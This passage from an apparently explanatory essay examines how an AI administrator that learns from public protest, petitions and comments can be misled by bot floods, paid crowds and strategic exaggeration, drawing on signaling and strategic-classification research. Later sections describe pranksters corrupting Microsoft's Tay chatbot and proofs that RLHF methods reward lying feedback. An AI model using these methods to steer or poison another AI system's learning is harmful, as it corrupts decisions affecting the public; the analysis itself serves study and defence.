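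The main experiments do not test flooding, and the researchers removed most of the duplicate comments before they began. They grouped near-identical comments using MinHash, an algorithm that estimates how much text two documents share, and took claims only from representatives of each group. This was sensible for their purpose, given that 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments came from the FCC. A million copies of a form letter become a single group. But the method depends on shared wording, which the machine paraphrase already offered by campaign apps removes. Five thousand versions of one organiser's message could end up in thousands of groups, each of which would look like a separate opinion.

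Spangher and colleagues recognise part of the danger, warning that better imitation of style could help more comments get past agencies' filters. A researcher could measure the danger by taking a real docket, adding growing numbers of machine-paraphrased comments on one side, and recording how far the software's summary shifted with each addition. The same test could show whether the summary still included objections that only a few real people had raised.

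## What does turnout reveal when some people would protest regardless?

In the worked example, a protest either happened or didn't, and staged protests lowered the probability of harm that the administrator inferred from a protest from 67% to 29%. Real crowds also vary in size, and some people in any crowd would have come whatever the policy was doing. Economists and political scientists have formally modeled how a policymaker should interpret turnout under those conditions. Their models are about human governments, but the policymaker in them updates by Bayes' rule, as the administrator does, so the results apply to the administrator more easily than evidence about real officials does.

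### Subtracting the people who always come

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) divides citizens by how strongly they prefer one policy to another. Some extremists protest regardless of what they privately know, to manipulate the leader's decision. Others stay home, hoping an uninformed leader will choose what they want anyway. Many moderates are so nearly indifferent that protesting isn't worth the trouble. Only the remaining moderates, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, decide whether to protest based on what they know about the policy, so only their turnout is informative.

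The leader subtracts the estimated number of extremists, who would protest regardless, from the turnout and changes the policy if the remaining number of activist moderates passes a threshold. Suppose 900 people march in a town where about 300 would march against anything, and the leader needs 500 activist moderates to be convinced. Subtracting 300 leaves about 600, so the leader concedes. The leader can still learn from the turnout because the number of extremists is roughly known. But if there could be anywhere from 100 to 700 extremists, there could be anywhere from 200 to 800 activist moderates, and the leader can't tell whether they pass the threshold.

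On this logic, an administrator should worry less about the number of fake participants than about how unpredictable that number is. If a bot farm adds ten thousand signatures to every petition, the administrator can subtract ten thousand. If it adds them to only some petitions, the real support for every petition becomes hard to judge.

### When a crowd of any size conveys nothing

*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) shows that if each person's information is too imprecise, protest turnout can't combine it, however many informed people there are. This can happen even when the policymaker's interests differ only slightly from the citizens', and a larger difference makes it more likely. In an election with a fixed voting rule, by contrast, votes usually do combine what people know, even if each voter knows only a little.

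The reason is easiest to see in a game that *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) uses to test the theory. A computer picks one of two jars at random. The gold jar holds 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, and the silver jar holds the reverse. Five citizens each privately draw one ball from the picked jar and may then send a free message, "Do not choose the Silver Jar." A policymaker sees how many messages arrived and chooses a jar. Everyone earns more if this choice matches the computer's, but the payoffs are set so that, with no other information, the policymaker should choose silver and the citizens would prefer gold. Silver is therefore the status quo, and sending the message is a protest against it.

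In the low-conflict version, the policymaker does better choosing gold once its probability passes about 52%, while the citizens want gold above about 45%. If the citizens report honestly, three messages are enough to change the policymaker's mind. A citizen who drew a silver ball can therefore change the decision by sending a false message only if exactly two others have sent one. In that case the five balls are two gold and three silver, and the probability of gold is 40%. That is below the level at which she wants gold, so it is in her interest to report honestly and send nothing.

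In the high-conflict version, the policymaker needs a probability of about 77% to choose gold, but the citizens want gold at anything above 13%. It now takes four messages to persuade the policymaker. A message from a citizen with a silver ball makes a difference only if three others have drawn gold, and in that case the probability of gold is 60%. That is too low for the policymaker but well above the citizen's 13% threshold, so the citizen sends the message, as does everyone else with a silver ball. The policymaker knows this, learns nothing about the jar from the messages and chooses silver, even though every sender sincerely wants gold.

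More citizens would not make honest reporting possible, because the policymaker would demand more messages, and a citizen whose message tipped the decision would again find the odds good enough for her. Better information would help, but by the paper's condition, the balls in the high-conflict game would have to match the jar at least 83% of the time, rather than 60%. The result also depends on the policymaker deciding after seeing the messages, without committing to a rule in advance.

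### What people did with the jars

Battaglini and colleagues ran the game with 177 students at New York University and 721 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The students played fifty rounds and learned the true jar after each one, while the online players made thirty choices without feedback. Most groups had five citizens, but some online groups had fifty. The instructions called the players "first movers" and "second movers" and did not mention protest.

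In the high-conflict game, the colour of a citizen's ball made a large difference to whether they sent the message, though the theory predicts it should make none. In every version, citizens with a gold ball sent the message 75% to 92% of the time. Those with a silver ball sent it 12% to 15% of the time under low conflict and 35% to 40% under high conflict. High conflict more than doubled these misleading messages, though most people with a silver ball still sent none. Earlier experiments with free messages also found people more honest than the theory predicts.

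Policymakers paid less attention to the messages when conflict was high. Online, they also made worse decisions, less often choosing the jar that someone who had seen every ball would have chosen. In the laboratory, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Decisions were not significantly better with fifty citizens than with five.

Excess honesty would help an administrator that relied on easy ways of expressing dissent, such as signatures. But the players were individuals with a few dollars at stake, and a professional organiser might not share their scruples. The operator of a bot farm would not share them either, and that one person decides what all the bots send.

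In another version, citizens belonged to groups of five and saw the colours the others in their group had drawn. Sharing gives each person more precise information, so the theory predicts that large enough groups can make protest informative again. Citizens followed the majority of their group, and their messages became more informative both online and in the laboratory. Policymakers responded more strongly in the laboratory and barely changed their response online, but their decisions improved significantly only online.

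This complicates the case against coordination. A group that shares evidence acts together, so the administrator hears fewer independent voices, but each reflects more evidence. Sharing was safe in the experiment because the computer accurately displayed the colours of the balls people had drawn, and all the citizens wanted the same thing. Battaglini and colleagues say that future work should allow people to withhold information or share false information. A campaign organiser who chose which balls the group saw could direct its protest even if every member acted in good faith.

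### Who joins at what cost

Marching takes time and sometimes courage, and crowd counts are inexact, whereas messages in the jar game were free and the policymaker counted them exactly. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, added costs and noise to Battaglini's model. They work through the result for a very large population in their 2024 revision.

Each citizen has some private evidence about whether the grievance is real. The burden of taking part varies between citizens, and it is negative for those who enjoy the day out. One marcher almost never changes the decision in a large population, but citizens are altruistic, so even a small chance of benefiting everybody is worth something to them. A citizen marches if this expected benefit is greater than her burden. Citizens whose evidence points to a real grievance expect a larger benefit from a concession,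 so they will accept a greater burden.

People who find protesting very burdensome stay home whatever they know, and people who find it easy or rewarding always march. Those in between march only if their evidence suggests the grievance is real. Ekmekci and Lauermann call them informative citizens, and they are the only reason turnout is higher when the grievance is real.

Besides these citizens, a random number of activists take part regardless of the evidence. Their number follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and its standard deviation is the noise. The noise can also represent errors in counting the crowd or doubt about how many people came for entertainment or money, and the paper mentions astroturfing as an example. Uncertainty about what a crowd is demanding probably has a similar effect. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of how protest affects attention in the US Congress,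 argues that protests with focused messages are more likely to affect policy than those with unfocused ones.

The policymaker sees only the total turnout and changes the policy if turnout passes a tipping point. The tipping point depends on the burden of proof, which is how much evidence the policymaker needs before it changes the policy. For example, if the policymaker starts at a 20% probability of harm and concedes above 50%, the odds of harm must rise from 1:4 to above 1:1. It therefore needs evidence that is more than four times as likely if the grievance is real as if it is not.

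With normally distributed noise, the strength of the evidence has a simple form:

evidence ratio = exp[gap × (observed turnout − midpoint) ÷ noise²]

The gap is the difference between the turnout the administrator expects if the grievance is real and the turnout it expects if the grievance is not real. The midpoint is halfway between those two turnouts, and "exp" means raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power in brackets.

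Suppose the administrator expects 10% of the population to protest if the grievance is real and 6% if it is not, and 10% turn out. The two expected turnouts differ by 4 points, and the actual turnout is 2 points above their midpoint. With noise of 2 points, the exponent is 4 × 2 ÷ 2² = 2, so the evidence favours a real grievance by about 7.4 to 1. The administrator raises its estimate that the grievance is real from 20% to 65%, and concedes. With noise of 8 points, the exponent is 4 × 2 ÷ 8² = 0.125, the ratio is about 1.13 to 1, and the estimate rises only to 22%.

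More noise also raises the turnout at which the administrator concedes. With 2 points of noise, it concedes once turnout passes 9.4%. With 8 points, it needs 30%, three times the turnout it would expect for a real grievance.

### How noise drives real protesters away

The calculation for 8 points of noise assumes that real protesters keep coming as before, but in this model they would not. If the grievance is real, an extra 1% of the population on the street raises the chance of a concession by about 17 percentage points when there are 2 points of noise, but by only about a quarter of a percentage point when there are 8. A person who would give up a day's pay for a 17-point increase has little reason to do so for a quarter of a point.

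Once she and others like her stay at home, turnout in a real grievance falls closer to the turnout without one. The narrower gap makes any given crowd weaker evidence, so the tipping point rises further. If the gap in the 8-point case shrank from 4 points to 2, the administrator would need a turnout of 51%. Protest then sways the decision even less, and more of the informative citizens stay at home.

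Ekmekci and Lauermann derive a formula for where this ends if costs are evenly spread across the population. Suppose that at 2 points of noise, with the 4-point gap, nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Raising the noise and holding everything else fixed gives these results:

| Noise (points) | Gap in expected turnout (points) | Evidence if turnout is as high as expected for a real grievance |
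|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Just under 2.45 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

The damage is gradual until the noise reaches about 2.45 points, and then informative protest ends. In this example, someone could destroy protest as a source of evidence by raising the noise by less than a quarter. The exact figure depends on the starting point and the assumption about costs. Real people would not calculate their incentives so precisely, so an actual collapse might be slower. The mechanism requires only that people protest less when they think it's pointless.

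The administrator might not notice the collapse, because activists and people who enjoy marching would still turn out. The size of the crowds would no longer depend on whether the policy was doing harm. Getting rid of the fakes might not be enough to reverse the collapse, because the model always has a second stable outcome, in which the policymaker ignores protest and nobody marches to inform it. Less noise makes the informative outcome possible again but gives nobody a reason to go first.

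The burden of proof affects how easily noise can make protest uninformative. If the administrator starts exactly at the point where it would concede, even weak evidence can sway it, and in the model some informative protest survives any amount of noise. Informative protest can collapse suddenly when the administrator is fairly confident in its policy and needs a lot of convincing.

The feedback can also work in the opposite direction. When turnout is already very informative, some people stay at home because the protest will probably succeed or fail without them. Ekmekci and Lauermann cite a field experiment in Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement, in which people became less likely to protest the more they expected others to turn out. This is evidence of free-riding in one movement, and it suggests that participation there was not close to this kind of collapse.

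The activists in the model also turn up at random, so they distort turnout less than a deliberate faker would. The organised group in the administrator's worked example staged protests only when there would otherwise have been none. If the activists did the same, they would raise turnout mainly when the grievance was not real. That would directly narrow the gap between that turnout and turnout when the grievance is real, as well as adding noise.

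Noise in turnout can even determine which side protests. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, Lohmann (1995) lets people demonstrate for or against the status quo and treats staying at home as informative too. Ekmekci and Lauermann also study two opposing protests and find that, if taking part is a burden for everyone, almost always only one survives. If one side's turnout is much noisier than the other's, the policymaker responds to it less, its supporters have less reason to come, and the protest dies out. They suggest this as one explanation for why people often march against a new airport or highway but rarely in favour of one. An administrator therefore could not infer from the absence of a counter-protest that everybody agreed with the protesters. A manipulator could also exploit this effect by adding fake protesters to the side it wanted to silence.

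### Why a cost can make a protest more credible

When citizens and the policymaker want roughly the same amount of evidence before changing course, protest is most informative if it is free, because costs keep some real protesters at home. In the low-conflict jar game, for example, people with silver balls had no wish to send the message, so charging for it could only discourage people with gold ones.

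In the high-conflict game, by contrast, a fee of $3 per message would make honest reporting each citizen's best choice. If everyone expects honest reporting, the policymaker switches to gold after four messages. The chance of tipping that decision is then worth $3.96 on average to a citizen with a gold ball and $2.49 to one with a silver ball, who thinks gold less likely. Both would send a free message, but at $3 only the citizen with the gold ball sends one, so the number of messages again reveals the number of gold balls. Battaglini and colleagues did not test a fee, so this is a prediction, and the honesty they observed suggests that a smaller fee might do nearly as well.

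Ekmekci and Lauermann prove a general version. If people with weaker evidence would still want to tip the decision, a protest that requires no sacrifice from anyone reveals almost nothing. When the sacrifice varies from person to person, turnout becomes informative because some people would protest only if they had seen real evidence of harm. With little enough noise, it becomes very informative, however much the interests of the citizens and the policymaker differ. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof rather than on the difference in interests that decided it in Battaglini's model.

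For the same reason, passion can reduce credibility. If the citizens' stakes in the jar game tripled, the message would be worth about $7.50 to someone with a silver ball, so she would pay the $3. In the model, raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the cost. A movement whose members care enormously may therefore tell the administrator less about the facts than one whose members had to think about whether to come. Likewise, a cost that deters strategic exaggeration over a small matter may not deter it over a large one.

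Lohmann (1993), in *Information, Access and Contributions*, applies the idea to lobbying. Groups whose interests match those of the policymaker's constituents get free access and report truthfully, while groups with conflicting interests have to pay a contribution to be believed. Barbera and Jackson (2016), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, treat mass protests before a revolution as costly signals that show citizens how many others are willing to take part.

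The cost of protesting is evidence of a person's views only if that person bears it. A marcher who gives up a day's pay shows that she thinks the cause is worth that much. If an organiser refunds the money, the march reveals the organiser's opinion of the cause instead, and its size depends on the organiser's budget. Paid crowds therefore damage a costly form of protest out of proportion to their size, because turnout is no longer good evidence that the marchers care about the cause.

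### Clicks, marches and people who can do neither

Signing an online petition takes much less effort than protesting in the street, but signatures can still be informative, depending on the issue. Residents who suspect that their tap water is contaminated may not want expensive repairs if the water is safe, so their signatures may be good evidence of contamination. Opponents of a tax mostly want it gone whether or not it harms the economy, so their signatures show how many people dislike the tax but are weak evidence of harm.

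Fake accounts are also far cheaper than hired marchers, which probably makes online turnout much noisier, since the number of fakes can jump from none to a million in a week. The administrator could assess the two counts separately and allow for a different amount of noise in each. If a march provided evidence of 7.4 to 1 and an independent petition 1.13 to 1, the combined evidence would be 8.4 to 1, which would raise the estimate from the 65% justified by the march alone to 68%. Faking the petition would therefore gain very little.

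In practice the two are connected, because people use easy online tools to organise demanding protests. *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* (Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) argues that social media reveals both how many people are ready to mobilise and what proportion of protesters are radicals. Its example is the French Yellow Vests uprising of 2018, in which online mobilisation first helped to organise large, peaceful protests. Those protests set off a second wave of more radical online activity, and street violence abruptly undermined the movement's popularity. A leader in Lohmann's model who saw that sequence would have to change the discount for extremists from week to week. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention a related argument, that easier organising has not made mass movements more effective and that their success rate has fallen.

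An administrator could respond by counting only protests that demand some sacrifice. Ekmekci and Lauermann's main model makes this look better than it is, because it assumes that how hard it is for a person to protest has nothing to do with what she knows. Suppose a government cuts disability benefits. Disabled people have the best evidence of the harm, but many of them would find a march difficult or impossible. If their absence lowered the expected turnout for a real grievance from 10% to 7%, the gap between that and the turnout expected without one would shrink from 4 points to 1. With 2 points of noise, a turnout of 7% would then provide evidence of only 1.13 to 1, so their absence would weaken the evidence as much as quadrupling the noise.

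The same would apply to carers, night-shift workers, people far from a city and migrants who fear deportation. A fixed fee also matters less to the rich, so a $3 fee separates strong evidence from weak only among people who value $3 equally. A wealthy person with a silver ball might pay it without thinking.

Because protesting takes effort, turnout also reveals some harms better than others. A policy that ruins five hundred people could fill a square, while one that wastes an hour a year for each of a million people might bring out nobody, although that adds up to more than a hundred years of lost time. Lohmann's apathetic moderates are like those million people. Each knows something about the policy, but none has enough at stake to protest, so the leader never learns what they know.

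The administrator would also affect how difficult or risky it is to protest, because it would decide how police treat demonstrators, whether a march needs a permit, and whether employers may sack people who attend. Making protest slightly harder or riskier might screen out people with weak evidence. Making it much harder or riskier would keep nearly everyone away, and an administrator that did not lower its expectations for turnout would take the small crowds as evidence that the policy was harmless.

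## How strongly should the administrator respond once people know that it responds?

In the turnout models, the administrator waited until each crowd had formed and then made the best decision the evidence allowed. But groups decide how hard to protest partly by what they expect to gain, so the strength of the response changes the evidence. A government that concedes a lot to big protests will see bigger protests, and the differences between them will be weaker evidence of who is really suffering. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) conclude that a decision-maker facing this problem should fix in advance a rule that responds less than the evidence seems to justify.

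### A response that alters its own evidence

Their examples are search engines that rank websites and colleges that read test scores, but the same structure fits protest. Each group has a grievance, a number for how much a policy hurts it. Each also has a gaming ability, meaning how cheaply it can inflate its visible protest beyond what the grievance alone would produce. The administrator sees only the protest:

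visible protest = grievance + m × response strength × gaming ability

The variable m is how easily anyone can inflate this kind of protest, so it would be higher for an online petition than for a march. Response strength, b, is how much the administrator concedes for each unit of visible protest. If b is zero, groups gain nothing by inflating their protest, so it matches their grievance exactly. As b rises, groups that are good at inflating protest show increasingly more protest than equally aggrieved groups that are not.

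The administrator wants its concession to equal the grievance. Take m = 1, and let grievance and gaming ability be unrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A mean of 0 does not imply that people are content or honest. It implies that the administrator has already subtracted the typical levels, so a group with a gaming ability of −1 is simply worse at inflating its protest than most. The concession is then b × grievance + b² × gaming ability, and the expected squared error is

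(1 − b)² + b⁴

The (1 − b)² part is the cost of giving real grievances too little, and the b⁴ part is the cost of rewarding gaming.

| Rule | Response strength (b) | Expected squared error | Response that the resulting protests would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore protest | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best rule under commitment | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

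An administrator that had studied protests only while they had no effect on policy would find that they matched grievances one for one, and would set b at 1, which is the naive rule. Groups would then inflate their protests until half of the variation in protest came from gaming, and the administrator's decisions would be as bad as if it had ignored protest.

If the administrator then relearned from the new protests, the best response to them would be only 0.5. Groups would then exaggerate less, so the best response to the next round of protests would be 0.8, to the round after that 0.61, and so on until the response settled at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point, because the response is the best one for the protests it provokes.

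The administrator can do better by committing to a rule in advance and keeping to it even when a different response looks better afterwards. At the fixed point, it already makes the best use of its evidence, so responding slightly less adds almost no error by itself. It also gives every group less reason to inflate its protest, which improves the evidence. Lowering the response from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the error caused by poor evidence from 0.32 to 0.26. Using the better evidence too cautiously adds back 0.03, for a total of 0.29.

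### Can an AI that keeps relearning hold to the rule?

At a response strength of 0.59, a group with a visible protest of 1 probably has a grievance of about 0.74, but the administrator concedes only 0.59. The group could fairly complain that the administrator believes its grievance is 0.74 and still concedes less. Raising the response to 0.74 would at first reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26, but the error would rise to 0.37 once groups expected the stronger response.

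This is awkward for an AI that learns what people want, because a system that always takes the action that looks best on current evidence ends up at the fixed point. To do better, it would have to compare whole rules by the protests each would provoke, choose one, and follow it even in cases where it could see a better response. A government is at least well placed to do this. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to its competitors, whereas a government has none.

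Whether the rule holds also depends on how often the administrator updates it. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, the side that adapts faster ends up following the other. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past that filter. If it retrains every few hours, spammers who change tactics once a week do better to write emails that will steer the retrained filter. Groups of ride-hailing drivers have similarly logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to treat the shortage as real and raise fares, and logged back on.

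An administrator that relearned every night would be as easy to steer as that pricing algorithm, at least for a movement that plans months ahead. Revising the rule once a year would make the administrator the slower side. But slower is not always better, because Zrnic and colleagues found that in one standard kind of prediction problem, both sides did better when the people led and the faster decision-maker followed.

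Frequent relearning might also never settle on one response strength. If m were 3 instead of 1, and groups adapted fully between updates, the administrator would swing forever between strengths of about 0.87 and 0.13 under these equations. At 0.87, the error would be about 5.2, five times as large as the error from ignoring protest. The best committed response would be one third, with an error of 0.56. In simulations of a related problem, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) found that periodic retraining, which is common in industry, can converge slowly or not at all.

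An administrator with a fixed rule could still learn about particular people. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models an authority that pays travellers to take public transport instead of driving and judges from their past choices how large a payment each one needs. The authority announces its method and the payment for each type of traveller in advance, and changes only its estimate of which type a person is. A traveller who wants a bigger payment has to act like someone who needs one, perhaps by driving on days when she would rather take the train. This limits what she can gain, and the limit is lower when the types are harder to tell apart, because she must keep up the act for longer.

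Fickinger and colleagues found a similar effect in a voting example with three voters and three options. A third of the possible preferences were open to manipulation when a vote had no other consequence for the voter, compared with a ninth when her choice also affected her directly. An administrator could use this effect by considering people's behavior over a year as well as their statements in a given week. Residents who claimed that a new road had made their homes unbearable would then have to live as if it had. This would not help against fake participants, because they have no daily lives to disrupt.

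### Groups that are bad at protesting

In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming is harmful only because some groups are better at it than others. If every group inflated its protest by the same amount, the administrator could subtract that amount and learn exactly how strong each grievance is, much as the leader in Lohmann's model subtracts the extremists who always march.

Suppose two groups each have a grievance of 1, and so deserve a concession of 1, but one has a gaming ability of 1 and the other −1. Under the naive rule, the skilled group gets 2 and the unskilled group gets nothing. Under the best committed rule, they get about 0.94 and 0.24. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.7 because the reward for gaming is proportional to b², so it falls faster than the response to real grievances, which is proportional to b. But the unskilled group still gets only about a quarter of what it deserves, and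 a group of average skill gets 0.59.

The administrator's error is larger when the people who suffer most are also the least able to show it, like the disabled people in the earlier example who cannot march against a benefit cut. If the correlation between grievance and gaming ability is −0.5, the error under the best committed rule rises from 0.29 to 0.43. If the correlation is +0.5, so that aggrieved groups tend to be good at protesting, the error falls to 0.15. The best response strength is similar in the two cases, at 0.56 and 0.61, so the administrator can't remove the extra error by adjusting it.

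The administrator should respond more strongly than the naive rule would in one situation. If aggrieved groups tend to be bad at inflating their protests, and protest is hard for anyone to inflate, visible protests understate how much grievances differ, and the best b can be above 1. An administrator that assumed exaggeration was always the main problem would respond too weakly in this case.

Braverman and Garg's *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers a majority and a minority that have identical qualifications for some benefit but face different costs of manipulation. The decision-maker picks the single cut-off that gives the most accurate decisions overall. In the paper's example, across a wide range of costs, the minority got less accurate decisions whether manipulation cost it more or less than it cost the majority, because the cut-off suits the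 larger group.

### What the model leaves out

Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised and their point as qualitative. The figures above therefore illustrate why a committed response should be weaker, but 0.59 is not a recommended value. The model omits several factors that could change the direction of the result as well as its size.

The most important caveat is that differences in gaming ability may really be differences in how badly groups want the concession, rather than in how easily they can inflate a protest, since the same equation fits both. A group that wants the concession more may have more at stake, so it isn't obvious that the administrator should filter out the extra noise it makes. Frankel and Kartik show that if the administrator also wanted its concession to reflect how badly groups want it, and gave that more than about 38% of the weight when m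 = 1, the best committed rule would respond more strongly than the fixed point. Whether to respond more or less strongly than the fixed point therefore depends on whether loud groups are skilled at inflating protests or desperate for the concession, and the administrator can't tell which from the size of a protest.

In the model, every group also protests in proportion to its grievance even when protest achieves nothing. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's turnout model, by contrast, people with real evidence stay at home once protest stops influencing decisions. Cutting the response from 0.68 to 0.59 would probably keep some of them at home, and the formula leaves out this loss. But it also leaves out the time and money that people spend on inflating their protests, and a government that counted this as a loss would respond less.

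The best committed response shrinks towards zero as the variance in people's ability to game the system grows. A few groups with bot farms could therefore give the administrator good reason to nearly ignore the kind of protest they fake, which would hurt everybody who used it honestly. Frankel and Kartik suggest relying more on signals that are harder to manipulate, which for the administrator could mean giving marches more weight than clicks.

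### Secret rules

If groups exaggerate because they know the rule, the administrator could try hiding it, but people would still try to work it out. In Germany, campaigners asked the public to donate their credit records to help reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring firm. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied a lender whose applicants guess its rule from what happened to people they know. They call the extra error from hiding a rule, compared with publishing it, the "price of opacity".

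Keeping a rule secret can do a lot of harm even when people guess it almost correctly. Loan applicants who fall short of the line make just enough effort to cross it where they think it is. If they place it slightly too low, many stop just short, including some who deserved the loan and would have got it under a published rule. The lender also no longer knows what rule people are responding to. In experiments with data on loan requests, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections. If the administrator kept its rule secret, a union that had dealt with it for years would have a good idea of what worked, while tenants organising for the first time would not.

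Ghalme and colleagues found cases where secrecy helped a decision-maker. But *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) proves that secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes when people respond to an average of past rules because they can't see the current one.

Evidence from real people suggests that publishing a rule need not make it much less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and offered them money if it classified them as, say, high earners. When participants learned the rule, the accuracy of standard methods fell by an average of 23%, compared with about 8% for a method that gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to fake. Outgoing texts, for example, were easier to fake than incoming calls, which depend on somebody else. The stakes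 were small and each person acted alone, so an organised campaign might reduce accuracy more.

The administrator could also keep its rule partly secret. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that tells job applicants it will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Applicants who are weak in one have to prepare for both, and many will find that too much work. In experiments with simulated applicants, the right amount of ambiguity could make decisions more accurate than full disclosure. The administrator might announce that it will check complaints about a road either by interviewing residents or by measuring noise in their homes. A committee that planned to exaggerate would then have to prepare for both.

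However, adding another possible test never makes it easier for deserving people to be certain of passing, and usually makes it harder. The approach also assumes that people prepare for the worst case. A well-funded campaign could instead prepare for one test, fail if it faced another, and try again the next month.

### Lotteries

A rule can also be public and random. Adapting an example from Braverman and Garg, suppose the administrator scores protests from 1 to 100, and a group deserves a concession if its honest score would be at least 50. Each point a group adds by exaggerating cancels a third of what it would gain from the concession. If the administrator concedes at 50, groups at 48 and 49 will exaggerate and get the concession. If it concedes at 52, only deserving groups will find it worthwhile to reach that score, but those at 50 and 51 will have to exaggerate to get what they deserve.

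Now suppose that the administrator concedes a third of the time at 49, two thirds of the time at 50 and always from 51. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the better chance of a concession from an extra point is worth no more than the effort of faking it. However, a group at 49 sometimes wins and a group at 50 sometimes loses. With one group at each score, these mistakes add up to two thirds of a wrong decision on average, whereas the cut-off of 52 makes deserving groups waste effort worth one whole concession. Braverman and Garg proved that, for a broad class of assumptions about how much effort manipulation takes, the random rule that best balances accuracy and wasted effort gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

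This rule has the same weakness as the committed rule in Frankel and Kartik's model. Once every group protests honestly, the administrator can see that 50 deserves a concession and 49 does not, and its decisions would be more accurate if it dropped the lottery. Braverman and Garg show that any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed cut-off has this problem. They suggest making the decision-maker's information noisier instead, because it is easier to withhold information from an institution than to make it ignore what it has. For example, an administrator might receive only rough bands of turnout. But noise also weakens honest protest, as in the turnout models, so it would help only if gaming did more harm than the noise.

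Lotteries are also hard to defend in public. Two towns with identical protests could get different answers, which the law may forbid in some settings. Araldo and colleagues rule out random payments in their model because they think citizens would not accept them from a government. For the same reason, they argue that a public authority must fix and announce its rules in advance.

### Rules that make exaggeration pointless

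Instead of weakening its response, the administrator could use a rule under which nobody gains by exaggerating. Suppose five districts share a flood-defence budget, and they want it to be 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 million. An administrator that takes the mean will spend 5 million. If the district that wants 9 million claims to want 19 million, the mean rises to 7 million. If the administrator uses the median, the middle value when the claims are in order, the budget stays at 5 million.

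The other districts can't gain by lying either. The district that wants 3 can move the median only by claiming more than 5, which would raise the budget when it wants a lower one. The district that wants 9 can move it only by claiming less than 5, which would lower the budget when it wants a higher one. The district that wants 5 already has what it wants. This holds for any odd number of districts, provided that each has one ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. A district would not have single-peaked preferences if it wanted either a complete sea wall or none, because half a wall would push the water into its streets.

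The median ignores strength of feeling. The budget stays at 5 whether the district that wants 9 would otherwise lose a few gardens or every house. The other four districts might care very little, and then a budget of 8 or 9 would do less total harm. Ignoring strength of feeling protects the administrator from districts that pretend to be desperate, but it also gives no extra weight to districts that are. The protection covers only exaggeration by real groups, since invented districts could still move the median. Quadratic voting is designed to take strength of feeling into account by making each extra vote on an issue cost more than the one before.

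The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no general rule can avoid these limits. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from three or more options, each of which could win, using the rankings of a fixed set of people who may rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, either one person is a dictator who always gets her favourite, or in some situations somebody can get a better result by misreporting her ranking.

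Apart from dictatorship, every rule that always rewards honesty must therefore break one of the theorem's assumptions. The median does so by requiring single-peaked preferences, and a majority vote by limiting the choice to two options. Gibbard extended the result to lotteries in 1978. A lottery that always rewards honesty must be a mixture of rules that allow only two results and rules that let one person choose. Drawing one citizen's name at random and doing what she wants would give no one a reason to lie, but it would usually be a very bad way to set a flood budget.

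The theorem proves that profitable lies exist but leaves open whether people can find them. Fickinger and colleagues showed that, for one widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly calculate the most profitable lie, a task some researchers had hoped would be too hard. An organiser with the right software could do this for a whole movement.

### What honesty costs a system that learns from several people

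Existing AI systems already learn from people who may have their own aims. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had taught it to include racist remarks in its posts. They sent it large numbers of extreme messages, which was something like strategic exaggeration and flooding combined.

Developers now train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the system infers what they value. The usual methods assume that the comparisons are honest. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences reward lying.

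One of their examples is easy to restate as a policy choice. A city has two groups of residents, one that cares only about buses and one that cares only about parks. Plan A gives each group a benefit of ½. Plan B gives the bus group ¾ and the park group nothing. If both groups are honest, the system chooses plan A, which has a total benefit of 1. Now suppose the bus group pretends to dislike parks as much as it likes buses. Plan A then seems to be worth nothing to the bus group, because the invented loss from the parks cancels the gain from the buses. Plan A's total falls to ½, so the system chooses plan B, which has a total of ¾. The bus group gains ¼ and the park group loses ½, even though the bus group never exaggerated how much it wanted buses.

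In the worst case, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. A method can prevent this by ensuring that nobody gains by lying, but its worst-case welfare is then at most 1/k of what the best policy would achieve, where k is the number of people giving feedback. More data does not raise this limit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either obey one person, even if everybody else wants the opposite, or choose between two fixed options, even if both are useless to everyone.

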